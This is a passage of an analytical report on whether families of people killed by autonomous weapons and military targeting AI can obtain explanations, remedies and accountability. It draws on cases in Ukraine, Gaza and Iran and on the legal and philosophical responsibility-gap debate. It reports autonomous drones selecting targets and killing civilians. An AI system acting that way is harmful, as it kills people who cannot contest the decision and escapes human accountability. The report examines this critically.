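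Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. It said it doesn't sell them in Russia and can't track each one through resellers. But a manufacturer of general-purpose computers can't say what software someone else installed. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous system killing civilians, while Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, wrote only that it "may be the first case."

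If the reconstruction is right, the three people died because a drone looking for fuel tanks couldn't get past a building, not because its software mistook them for something else. Even a perfect explanation of how it recognised propane tanks would tell their families very little. They would learn more from knowing why its makers thought it could fly safely between buildings, and whether anyone had tested that.

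They would also need to know why someone sent it to a petrol station. An attacker might justify the strike by arguing that the station supplied military vehicles, but that justification would have to come from Russia. Neither Meduza's nor The Insider's account includes comment from Russian officials. In September, Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) told Russian readers that Molniya drones could find targets by themselves, but it too was quoting Beskrestnov.

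UN officials have responded to the reports but have not explained this strike. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed alarm at reports of fully autonomous drones killing people in Ukraine and called for a ban, according to AFPBB News' *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (2026). In October, UN-appointed investigators found that Russian authorities had committed war crimes by attacking civilians, according to the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2026). That finding concerns Russia's wider campaign and doesn't establish who planned the attack on the petrol station or what they knew.

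### Bakhmut, Gaza and Iran

The earliest known deaths from this new kind of autonomous weapon may have occurred near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years before they became widely known. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field there and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, provided the information and said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area, he said.

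This account comes from a manufacturer with an interest in showing that its product works, and no independent investigation supports it. Soldiers are generally lawful targets, so their families have a weaker claim to a justification than the families in Zaporizhzhia. But a weapon that kills everyone in an area might not spare soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The families would need images from the drones to find out whether anyone in that field was surrendering.

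The disputed systems in Gaza are decision-support systems. The most detailed claims about them came from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. In articles published about eight weeks and six months into the war, the officers described the systems Habsora and Lavender, and said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that the army didn't use AI to identify militants, and that analysts had to verify every target independently.

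These accounts still conflict, and Kahn and colleagues doubt the claim that officers spent only seconds on each target. Even if everything the officers said were true, it would describe only a system and a policy. A woman in Gaza whose brother died at home would still not know whether Lavender had listed him or a neighbour, or whether the army had chosen the building some other way.

The United States used decision-support systems in its strikes on Iran in early 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI tools helped staff sort through data and that people made the final decisions about what to shoot. That month the New York Times reported the preliminary findings of a military inquiry into the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, where Iranian officials said more than 150 people had died, most of them children. The inquiry reportedly blamed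 outdated intelligence about a site that had once been part of a military base. Neither Cooper's statement nor the reported findings established whether software had suggested the school as a target.

| Case | Kind of system | Who gave the account | How long after | Standing of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia | Autonomous weapon | Ukrainian officials and experts | Seven weeks | Investigation by the side under attack |
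| Bakhmut | Autonomous weapon | The drones' maker | About two years | Maker's statement |
| Gaza | Decision-support systems | Unnamed Israeli officers; the army in reply | Two to six months into the war | Allegations, which the army disputes |
| Iran | Decision-support systems | A US commander; press reports of an inquiry | Weeks | General statement; preliminary finding about one strike |

All of these accounts reached the public through the press or an official's broadcast statement, and each came out because someone had a reason to talk. Ukraine wanted to expose a Russian weapon, a manufacturer wanted to show what its drones could do, and some Israeli officers objected to what they had been doing. Families can't depend on someone having such a reason. The reported finding on Minab came closest to telling families why their relatives had died. That finding concerned old data, which could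 have misled a human planner just as easily as a computer.

### What families can claim under human rights law

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a joint report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that autonomous weapons threaten six rights and principles, including the right to a remedy. After a gross violation of human rights law or a serious violation of the law of war, a state has to prosecute those responsible and provide reparations to the victims. Reparations can include money, medical care, a public apology and changes to prevent similar violations.

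Families also have a claim to an investigation, even before anyone has established a violation. The Minnesota Protocol, a set of UN guidelines on suspicious deaths, calls for prompt, thorough, independent and transparent investigations, and gives relatives the right to take part and receive information. When an attack in war causes casualties, it recommends that armies look into the facts, including how accurate the targeting was. If they find reason to suspect a war crime, a full investigation should follow.

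The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in its General Comment 36 of 2019 that states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, the legal basis for specific attacks, how they identify targets, and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. For an autonomous weapon, that could include the target profile and the reasons for choosing an unsupervised mode. General comments carry authority but don't bind states as a treaty does.

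These rights have two large limits. In armed conflict, the law of war largely determines whether a killing is "arbitrary", the word that human rights treaties use for killings they forbid. An attack on a launcher that killed a farmer nearby would usually be lawful under both the law of war and human rights law if it was proportionate and careful. The farmer's family might receive an honest investigation and still have no right to compensation.

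The other limit is that human rights treaties bind a state only towards people within its jurisdiction, and governments dispute whether that includes someone they bomb in another country. The Committee thinks it can, if the state's military action directly and foreseeably affects that person's right to life. The United States and Israel have long resisted applying the treaty outside their own territory. Families in Zaporizhzhia also can't take a complaint about what Russia did in 2026 to the European Court, because Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

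Ukraine owes the families an investigation too, since the deaths occurred on its territory. It can examine wreckage and question witnesses, but it can't summon the Russian officer who chose the petrol station.

### Does the machine create the gap?

Human Rights Watch fears that autonomous weapons would leave victims with nobody to hold to account. Prosecutors would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable acts of a machine the operator didn't understand, and families would face legal obstacles to suing the programmers. The organization wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those that work without meaningful human control.

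The law professor Michael Schmitt had already disputed much of this reasoning in 2013, in a reply to an earlier Human Rights Watch report. He argued that the people who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for its use, including the precautions they take. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts this works when the weapon flies out of contact and its users have chosen only a category of target. Others reject the idea that the weapons are inherently unlawful. In Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), the security specialist Matthew Rosenquist accepts their use against military targets and expects some governments to use them to strike more precisely.

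Human Rights Watch's argument needs a qualification when applied to remedies, because a state can owe reparations even if no individual is guilty of a crime. UN principles adopted in 2005 treat someone as a victim whether or not anyone has identified or convicted the perpetrator. A family could therefore win compensation from a state without proving what any operator intended. The next section covers whether courts can punish individuals.

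The family would still have to show that the state had broken the law, and this is the step that an autonomous weapon complicates most. The wreckage of a farm truck looks the same whether the weapon's users had tested it carefully or knew that it often mistook such trucks for launchers. The attacker holds the test reports and mission settings that could settle the question. A court could order the state to produce those records and draw conclusions against it if it refused, but that works only if the state accepts the court's authority.

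### Narrower duties in the law of war

The law of war doesn't give families a general right to learn why a strike killed their relative. States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. Additional Protocol I recognises families' right to know the fate of their relatives, which mainly concerns people who are missing or whose bodies lie in enemy territory. An army can satisfy this right by confirming that a relative is dead and saying where the body is buried.

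Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state liable to pay compensation if it violates the rules, and responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. That should include launching an autonomous weapon. But governments have traditionally settled such claims with each other, often in a peace agreement, and courts have been reluctant to let individuals bring them.

A German case shows how little a family may be able to claim even when it is known who made the decision. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein called in an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, believing the people around them were insurgents. Many were civilians collecting fuel. Abdul Hanan lost two sons, aged twelve and eight.

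German prosecutors closed their investigation of Klein after concluding that he hadn't expected civilians to be there. In 2016, Germany's highest civil court rejected claims for compensation by other relatives of the dead. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hanan, who had complained that the investigation was inadequate. Germany had by then made voluntary payments of 5,000 dollars to affected families, without accepting legal liability.

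Hanan at least had an explanation to challenge. Investigators could question Colonel Klein, examine what his informant had told him and study video from the aircraft. If an autonomous weapon had found the tankers by itself, they could have asked Klein why he launched it, but he couldn't have told them why he thought the people around the tankers were insurgents, because he would never have considered them.

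### Payments and apologies

Voluntary payments partly fill the gap the law leaves after a lawful strike. The United States has often paid condolence money in Afghanistan and Iraq without admitting fault. These payments can reach a family faster than money from a lawsuit would, and they don't require proof of a crime. But they also let an army close a case without saying much about it. Families have no right to appeal if the army refuses to pay or offers too little.

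The value of an apology depends on what the military admits. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People chose the target and controlled the drone. The Pentagon at first maintained that it had stopped an attack by Islamic State. Journalists then traced the targeted driver's movements that day and found that he worked for an aid organisation. Nineteen days after the strike, the military admitted that its intelligence had been wrong, apologised and promised payments.

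An equivalent apology for an autonomous strike would need to identify a human decision, such as "We used this weapon near a petrol station without testing whether it could avoid buildings." The family could dispute that account, whereas "The system malfunctioned" describes only the machine. Some families would reject even a full and accurate apology, for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy.

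### Why explanations don't reach families

Military secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, since publishing a target profile would help the enemy hide. Secrecy can also protect an army from embarrassment, and outsiders often can't tell which purpose it serves.

Companies that make recognition software may refuse to reveal their training data or models because competitors could copy them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the UN experts' 2026 text on autonomous weapons gives technology companies no responsibility, although these companies guard their commercial secrets closely. Armies may understate their control over this obstacle, since they can refuse to buy software unless the contract lets investigators inspect it.

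Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that in jammed areas nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. The Zaporizhzhia investigation suggests that this is slightly too strong, because some drones failed to explode and investigators could read the unencrypted files described earlier. But press coverage of such findings gives attackers good reason to encrypt the files on later drones, which may make public explanations based on captured drones harder to produce.

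Families on the enemy's side also have nobody to ask. The relatives of Svirin and Karpii can't file a request with the Russian unit that launched the drone. A neutral body such as the ICRC can help trace missing people across a front line, but it usually works confidentially and can't make an army explain its targeting.

When an autonomous weapon kills someone, the person with the most to say about the decision can no longer contest it. If a computer rejects a loan application, the applicant can point out that it used the wrong income and ask for another decision. A man killed on a farm track could have told the weapon's users that the tubes on his truck were irrigation pipes. His relatives may be able to tell an inquiry the same thing if they know what he was carrying, but at most this can correct the record and change how later attacks are carried out.

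Some errors also can't be detected from a single death. Human Rights Watch warns that biased training data could make weapons more dangerous to people of colour and people with disabilities. For instance, software might treat an unfamiliar way of moving as a threat. To show this, a family would need to compare many strikes, and each army keeps information about its strikes to itself.

### Investigating strikes as if they were air crashes

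Rosenquist wants international rules to provide for reporting incidents with autonomous weapons and to establish authority to investigate them. Civil aviation is the usual model. Under its international rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and where its operator is based, can take part. The investigators' purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and they aim to publish a final report within a year.

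If this were applied to Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine would lead the investigation, and Russia would take part as the drone's operator and manufacturer. Investigators would examine the building, the flight path, the software version and the mission settings. They might recommend that no weapon of this type fly into a built-up area until its makers had made it better at avoiding obstacles.

Airlines cooperate with such investigations because they all want fewer crashes. Russia has no similar reason to help Ukraine interpret a Russian drone's software. Investigators can still establish some facts without the attacker's help, as they did after Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Fifteen months later, the Dutch Safety Board reported that a warhead from a Buk air-defence missile had brought the plane down. It based this on the wreckage, the flight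 recorders and fragments of the warhead. It didn't say who had fired the missile or why, which was a matter for a separate criminal investigation.

The families of the MH17 victims received a detailed causal explanation long before an official finding about who was responsible. Even the causal explanation would be harder to produce for an autonomous weapon, because investigators can identify a warhead from the shape of a metal fragment but can't learn from it what score a classifier gave to an object a second before impact.

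The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a body of independent experts provided for in Additional Protocol I, already exists to investigate violations in war. However, it needs the consent of the states involved. It did not carry out its first investigation until 2017, into an explosion that killed a paramedic with an international monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine. In 2019, Russia withdrew its general acceptance of the commission's authority. Lack of consent from governments has limited the commission's work, and a new commission for AI weapons would face the same problem.

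The aviation model could work sooner inside armies and alliances. If two allied countries use the same drone and it attacks a friendly vehicle, both will want to know why, and their investigators can share software that neither would show an enemy. Civilians could benefit from what the investigators learn. But if investigators promise witnesses that their statements won't lead to punishment, as aviation investigators try to do, families who want someone held to account will need a separate inquiry.

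### Disclosure and the security objection

Countries fighting for survival would have a serious objection to a rule requiring armies to explain every harmful strike. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* considers how a country at war should balance survival against ethics. The issue is practical for Ukraine, whose former defence minister said, according to Meduza, that its forces were testing weapons that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. If Ukraine published the features those weapons use to select targets while Russia published nothing, Russia would gain an advantage.

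That argument applies much more strongly to some information than to the rest:

| Information | Value to the enemy | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the dead person was the target or a bystander | Little | The family |
| Whether a person approved this particular target | Little, in most cases | The family |
| What went wrong, in general terms | Some | The family, perhaps after a delay |
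| Exact target profile and score needed to attack | High | Cleared investigators |
| Conditions in which the weapon fails | High | Cleared investigators |

An army could tell a family that "the weapon was searching for rocket launchers, your father was not its target, and it hit his truck after a navigation failure" without revealing how the weapon recognises a launcher. Even this short explanation would tell the family much more than those in the cases above appear to have learned from the attackers.

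Secrets also lose value with time. Once an army has replaced a software version, the old version's thresholds may be of little use to an enemy, so the army could release them after a fixed period. When the enemy has already captured a weapon and read its code, withholding what the code shows mostly keeps it from families. Russia can't conceal from Ukraine that some Molniya drones look for propane tanks, though it may still have reason to hide how newer versions differ.

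Investigators cleared to see secret material could examine the rest. Britain uses a similar arrangement in some court cases, where lawyers called special advocates see secret evidence and argue on behalf of a person who can't see it. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss it with that person. A bereaved family could likewise be told that an investigator found the strike lawful, but not why. The investigator should at least have to give the family a summary detailed enough to challenge. For example, if the finding relied on the father's truck being parked beside a launcher, the family would need to know that to reply that he had sold the truck a month earlier.

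Families would also have to trust that the army hadn't altered its records before the investigators saw them. A technique from cryptography could help. After each mission, the army would combine its record r with a secret random number s and run both through a hash function H, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short code:

h = H(r, s)

The army would immediately send the code, h, to a neutral body, which could learn practically nothing about the record from it. If an inquiry began a year later, the army would show r and s to cleared investigators, who would repeat the calculation. Changing a single digit of the record would produce a different code, so the investigators would know if someone had edited the record.

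Matching codes would prove only that the record hadn't changed since the army sent the code. They wouldn't show that the sensors had worked or that the army had recorded everything. To stop an army from leaving out awkward missions, the neutral body would need one code for every launch, with launches numbered in order. Armies might object that the number of launches is secret. They could disguise it by sending extra codes for missions that never happened, but would then have to prove to an inquiry which codes were dummies.

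None of this would force a hostile government to cooperate. It would mainly help families whose relatives died in strikes by states that accept some outside scrutiny. It would also let those states show that they had investigated honestly without publishing the weapon's weaknesses.

### Recording the casualties

Casualty recording needs much less cooperation from the attacker. Recorders collect the names of the dead and injured, with the time, the place and the likely weapon, and check them against hospital records, witnesses and photographs. They need to return to a case because the reported details can change. On the day of the Zaporizhzhia strike, officials counted two deaths and gave the young woman's age as 18, but later accounts listed three deaths and gave her age as 19.

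UN monitors already do this work in Ukraine on a large scale. *At least 15,000 civilian casualties documented in Ukraine in 2026* (Pieder, 2026) reports that an average of more than 400 civilians a week were killed or injured there in the first eight months of the year, 55% more than in the same period of 2025. In October alone, at least 372 were killed and 1,981 injured, or about 76 people a day, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). No investigation team could examine the software behind every one of those casualties, so recorders also help investigators decide which strikes most need a closer look.

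People who record drone attacks could make their records more useful by noting whether the drone had an antenna, a fibre-optic cable or a recognisable computer module. If they write only "drone", readers can't distinguish attacks by a pilot watching a screen from attacks by a machine acting alone. The explosion will often have destroyed the evidence, and recorders should then write "unknown" instead of guessing.

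Over many strikes, the records could show a pattern that no single family could see. Suppose minibuses make up 5% of the traffic on a road but 30% of the vehicles that one type of drone hits. The drone's software may be confusing minibuses with troop carriers, or the enemy may be using minibuses to move soldiers. Recorders couldn't tell which from the totals alone, but families and investigators could ask the army why that type of drone hits minibuses so often.

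A record can also support a claim for compensation. In 2023, the Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage in The Hague for losses from Russia's invasion, including the deaths of close relatives. In December 2025, more than thirty states signed a convention to create a commission that would decide such claims, though they had not settled where the money would come from. The families from the petrol station would need to show that their relatives died in an unlawful Russian attack, but not whether a soldier or a computer picked the propane tanks.

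## Does an explanation after the fact make anyone answerable?

A state can compensate families without anyone accepting blame. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. It never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone, according to *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016). In that case, people had decided to fire on that particular aircraft. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon picks the target.

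### The argument for an accountability gap

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that an ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case, because its behaviour depends on experiences that no manual could list.

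Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would use too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an AI does it.

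Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The programmers of a weapon that chooses its own targets can't control or foresee its choices.
3. The commander who launches it can't either.
4. The weapon makes the choice, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. There is nobody else to blame.
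6. So it isn't fair to blame anyone for the death.

Sparrow then argues that a war is just only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths it causes, which would make such weapons wrong to use. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents and nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. He thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

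### Where the argument is weak

The demand for foresight is too strong if it means foreseeing the particular death. A driver who speeds past a school can't know which child they might hit, but people would still blame the driver. A commander who knows that a weapon attacks 2% of the farm trucks it encounters can foresee that farmers may die. Matthias disagrees. In a footnote about lifts that learn, he says that a good average doesn't rule out errors and so can't settle who is responsible for one. That is a reasonable objection to blaming someone for the particular error, but people can still blame them for taking the risk.

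Programmers also have more control than the argument implies. Matthias is mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. If an army freezes a weapon's software before launch, engineers can test the exact version it will use, even if they can't trace how it reaches its decisions. Sparrow accepts that negligent designers are to blame, but he thinks designers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, because the buyer then takes on the risk.

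Sparrow concedes that a commander is responsible for what a weapon does if its autonomy only means that its behaviour is hard to predict. He compares launching it to firing long-range artillery, where the officer accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place and is responsible if they do. He thinks this reasoning fails only when a machine really chooses for itself, so that its orders influence its actions without determining them.

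Today's weapons are much closer to the artillery. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was reportedly looking for propane tanks because people had trained it to find them and sent it to a petrol station. But a gunner picks the spot where the shells should land, while the commander of an autonomous weapon may pick only a type of vehicle and an area. The commander also cannot knowingly accept a risk that they had no reason to suspect.

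The claim that nobody can punish a machine is easier to defend. Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind that people take seriously, and a robot whose gears need oil wouldn't satisfy a bereaved relative. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* reopens the question for more sophisticated machines, but punishing today's image classifiers would make no sense. Sparrow compares the robots he imagines to child soldiers, who can act independently of their commanders but can't be fully responsible for what they do.

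The argument is weakest where it assumes there is nobody else to blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the weapons do. This answers Sparrow's worry about treating officers unfairly, because the person has volunteered. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, so a criminal court can't convict a defence minister just for signing such an agreement. The promise would also mean little unless it came with a penalty, such as losing office.

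Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would assign responsibility through the chain of command, which already divides it among many people. One officer approves the weapon, another writes the rules for its use and a third launches it, and each can answer for their own part. With responsibility divided this way, an inquiry might find that many people each contributed a little but none did anything seriously wrong.

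These replies fill different gaps in responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish culpability, meaning who deserves blame, from moral accountability, public accountability and the active responsibility to prevent harm. If a general agrees in advance to answer for whatever a weapon does, a victim's family has someone to question, but the general may not deserve any blame.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

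Criminal law is mainly concerned with culpability. Under Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, the court can normally convict people only if they acted "with intent and knowledge". If someone died, they must have meant to cause the death or been aware that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that having contributed to the death isn't enough.

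It is hard to apply this standard to a known error rate. If a weapon attacks a share f of the farm trucks it encounters, and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one of n farm trucks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a weapon mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for military ones, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18% for 10 trucks, 87% for 100 and 99.8% for 300. A commander who has read the weapon's test report knows that it might kill a farmer on a quiet road and almost certainly will on a busy one. Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets no probability above which a commander counts as knowing that a death will occur.

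Even near-certainty wouldn't prove a war crime by itself. For example, the statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew both how many people were likely to die and how little the attack would achieve.

Other courts have set a lower standard. Crootof explains that war crimes law has generally covered recklessness as well as intent. The ICRC's commentary describes a reckless person as one who accepts that something might happen without being certain it will. Ordinary negligence isn't enough for a war crime, though the commentary says that careless soldiers may deserve disciplinary punishment. Crootof sees an easy case for prosecuting someone who programs a weapon to massacre villagers, or who recklessly releases a weapon in a city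 when it can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Her hard case is a weapon that does something terrible although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

Prosecutors sometimes rely on command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for a subordinate's crime if they had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that this doesn't work for autonomous weapons, because a machine can't have the state of mind that a crime requires and so commits no crime for a commander to prevent or punish. Crootof adds that a commander can't punish a weapon and may have no way to stop it.

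West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, calls worries about an accountability gap "overblown". Like Schmitt, she holds commanders responsible for their own decisions to launch. She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood how the weapon worked, used it lawfully and for its intended purpose, and responded properly if something went wrong. If the weapon had a fault nobody could have foreseen, West sees no war crime and therefore no gap.

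Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an accountability gap. West compares autonomous weapons with ordinary ones, which also kill people in accidents that lead to no prosecution. Human Rights Watch compares them with soldiers, who can stand trial for what they do. Replacing a faulty missile with an autonomous weapon might change accountability little, but replacing a soldier removes a person who could have stood trial.

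### When the state or the manufacturer has to pay

States are easier to connect to a strike, because they are responsible for their armed forces' acts, even those that exceed orders. West therefore argues that states that want the benefits of autonomous weapons must accept responsibility for the weapons' unlawful attacks, including those caused by unforeseeable software errors.

Mauri (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, thinks existing law leaves more room for excuses. Many duties in the law of war require only reasonable care, so a state doesn't break them if its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. For example, when Ethiopian aircraft damaged civilian sites in Eritrea, a claims commission attributed some of the damage to regrettable errors in aiming and did not hold Ethiopia responsible for it. If Mauri is right, a state might owe nothing for a weapon it had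 tested and used carefully, even if the weapon killed a farmer.

Mauri wants investigators to "interrogate" the weapon. They would need to find out whether it malfunctioned in a way its users should have known about or produced a false positive that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The state would be at fault in the first case. An explanation could therefore leave a victim's family worse off, because a clear account of an unforeseeable error would be the state's best defence.

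Human rights courts could ask more of states. In 2020, the European Court of Human Rights held Finland responsible for failing to protect ten people whom a gunman killed at a school. The police had no reason to know of any immediate threat to the victims, but the court still faulted them for not confiscating his gun. Mauri suggests that courts could judge the use of autonomous weapons just as strictly, but admits that this would stretch the law and wouldn't affect states that reject those courts' jurisdiction.

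Companies have more ways to avoid liability. Rethinking SLIC explains that a civil claim for negligence, unlike a prosecution, doesn't require criminal intent, so relatives could in principle sue the manufacturer over a defect. In practice, according to the Future of Life Institute, the robotics ethicist Peter Asaro says that an army could sue its supplier for a bad product, but "You don't really have liability in war." After the Vincennes disaster, relatives of some of the passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In 1992, an American appeals court rejected the claims because they arose from combat.

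Crootof proposes a remedy she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone with a defective product, for which the person responsible owes compensation but doesn't go to prison. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Domestic law often applies this rule to lawful but risky activities, such as keeping a dangerous animal. Crootof would apply it to states that use autonomous weapons, which would give them reason to make the weapons safer and use them less often.

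The 2016 proposal covers serious violations of the law of war. On Mauri's reading, a careful state that makes an honest mistake may not have violated that law, so the proposal might not cover the resulting harm. Crootof's later article, *War Torts* (2022), avoids this problem by proposing that states also pay for lawful civilian harm, whatever weapon caused it.

Mauri also proposes strict liability for false positives and points to a precedent in space law. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. If the object hits another country's satellite, the claimant must prove fault, since both countries chose to take part in a dangerous activity. A farmer under the path of an autonomous weapon is more like someone on the ground. Even with this rule, when a Soviet satellite came down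 in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid about half of what Canada asked for and never expressly accepted liability.

Crootof suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims, who often can't afford to sue a state. Governments would have to agree to it, and in 2016 only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted the general authority of the International Court of Justice. She thinks states might agree because they object less to paying than to being called criminals, as the Vincennes settlement suggests.

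Strict liability would help families who can't find out what went wrong, but it might make an explanation less likely. If a state owes the same amount whatever the cause, a tribunal doesn't need to ask why the weapon struck. The state would still have a financial reason to investigate, but not to publish the results. A treaty could require the state to give the family an explanation as well as the money.

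### What an explanation can and can't add

An explanation after a strike can reveal decisions people made. It might show that an officer loaded the wrong target profile, that a company hid bad test results, or that a commander launched the weapon over a crowded road after reading a warning not to. Prosecutors, disciplinary boards and courts can use these findings.

An explanation can also change what commanders know before the next strike. According to Crootof, the Yugoslav tribunal held that commanders have reason to know of a crime only if they receive information alarming enough to justify asking more questions. An inquiry into a fatal malfunction could produce such information. Command responsibility would still require a crime by a subordinate, but a commander who read the inquiry's report and launched the same weapon again without fixing it could be guilty of recklessness.

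However, an explanation can't create a decision that nobody made. After the Kunduz air strike, investigators could ask Colonel Klein what he had believed about the people around the tankers, but nobody holds such a belief when an autonomous weapon picks the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once jamming cuts a drone off from its operators, only what they did before launch can make them liable.

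Matthias observes that people who are responsible for something should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked. A commander who used an autonomous weapon can honestly say, "I accepted that we might hit some farm trucks," but not, "I thought your father was a soldier." The first answer may be enough for a court, and it is all that many artillery officers could offer. Sparrow would find it inadequate, since he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

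Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. On this view, being responsible means answering to the people an action affects and treating them as human beings, which complying with the law doesn't guarantee. An army could complete an excellent technical report but keep it from a victim's family, without ever answering to them. Sending a commander to meet the family and take their questions would do more to answer to them, even if the commander's explanation were much less detailed.

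### How explanations can move blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations can make it harder to see who is responsible. They discuss civilian systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and focus mainly on two ways blame can shift away from the designers.

An explanation may shift blame from a weapon's makers to its software. People often blame others according to their reasons for acting, and a system that gives reasons can seem to have intentions and know what it is doing. After a strike, the explanation "The weapon attacked because it judged the truck to be hostile" could have this effect, although weapons don't judge as soldiers do.

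Blame can also shift to the people the system makes decisions about. An explanation that tells a rejected applicant what would have changed the result can suggest that the applicant controlled it. In the earlier truck example, "Had it not been parked there" could likewise shift blame to the driver. This could cost the family money, because Crootof's strict liability rule would let a state defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

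Lima and colleagues mention users only briefly, suggesting that they may absorb blame that belongs to designers because users are closer to the harm. Elish (2019) develops this idea much further in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can likewise take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it. EPIC, summarizing her work, says that this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

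Crootof cites Elish's research on Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. The plane had stalled so badly that the stall alarm went silent. When the pilot took the right steps to recover, the alarm started again, which suggested to him that he was making things worse. It would be true to explain the crash by saying that the pilot failed to recover from the stall, but that would leave out the alarm's designers. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon could be in a similar position. They might have three seconds to read a confusing display, and the log would later show that they never pressed "abort".

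There are good replies to these arguments. Lima and colleagues base their argument on earlier research into how people blame machines, and they didn't test whether explanations change whom people blame. Explanations can also move blame back to the designers, for instance by revealing that engineers trained a classifier only on launchers standing on bare earth. And not every user is a crumple zone, since a commander who had two days to read the test results and could have refused to launch had far more control than a supervisor with three seconds.

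Lima and colleagues don't want to abandon explanations either. They recommend systems that people can understand from the start, and records of human decisions at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its failures. For a weapon, these records would show who designed the display and who decided that three seconds was enough, so investigators couldn't easily look only at the supervisor.

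### One strike, three findings

The following made-up case shows how much depends on what an inquiry finds. A weapon searching for rocket launchers attacks a farm truck and kills the driver. Investigators recover complete records, which could lead them to any of these findings:

- **Sensor fault.** The heat sensor failed in flight and showed a cold engine as hot. It had passed every inspection, and nobody had seen this fault before.
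- **Wrong target profile.** An officer loaded a profile for heavy trucks that was left over from an earlier mission, and a colleague skipped the required check.
- **Accepted error rate.** Everything worked as designed. The commander had read that the weapon attacks 2% of farm trucks and expected about 100 of them on the road, so the weapon was likely to hit about two.

Assume that the state has accepted the authority of the relevant courts, and that a war torts treaty covering lawful harm exists.

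| Route | Sensor fault | Wrong target profile | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
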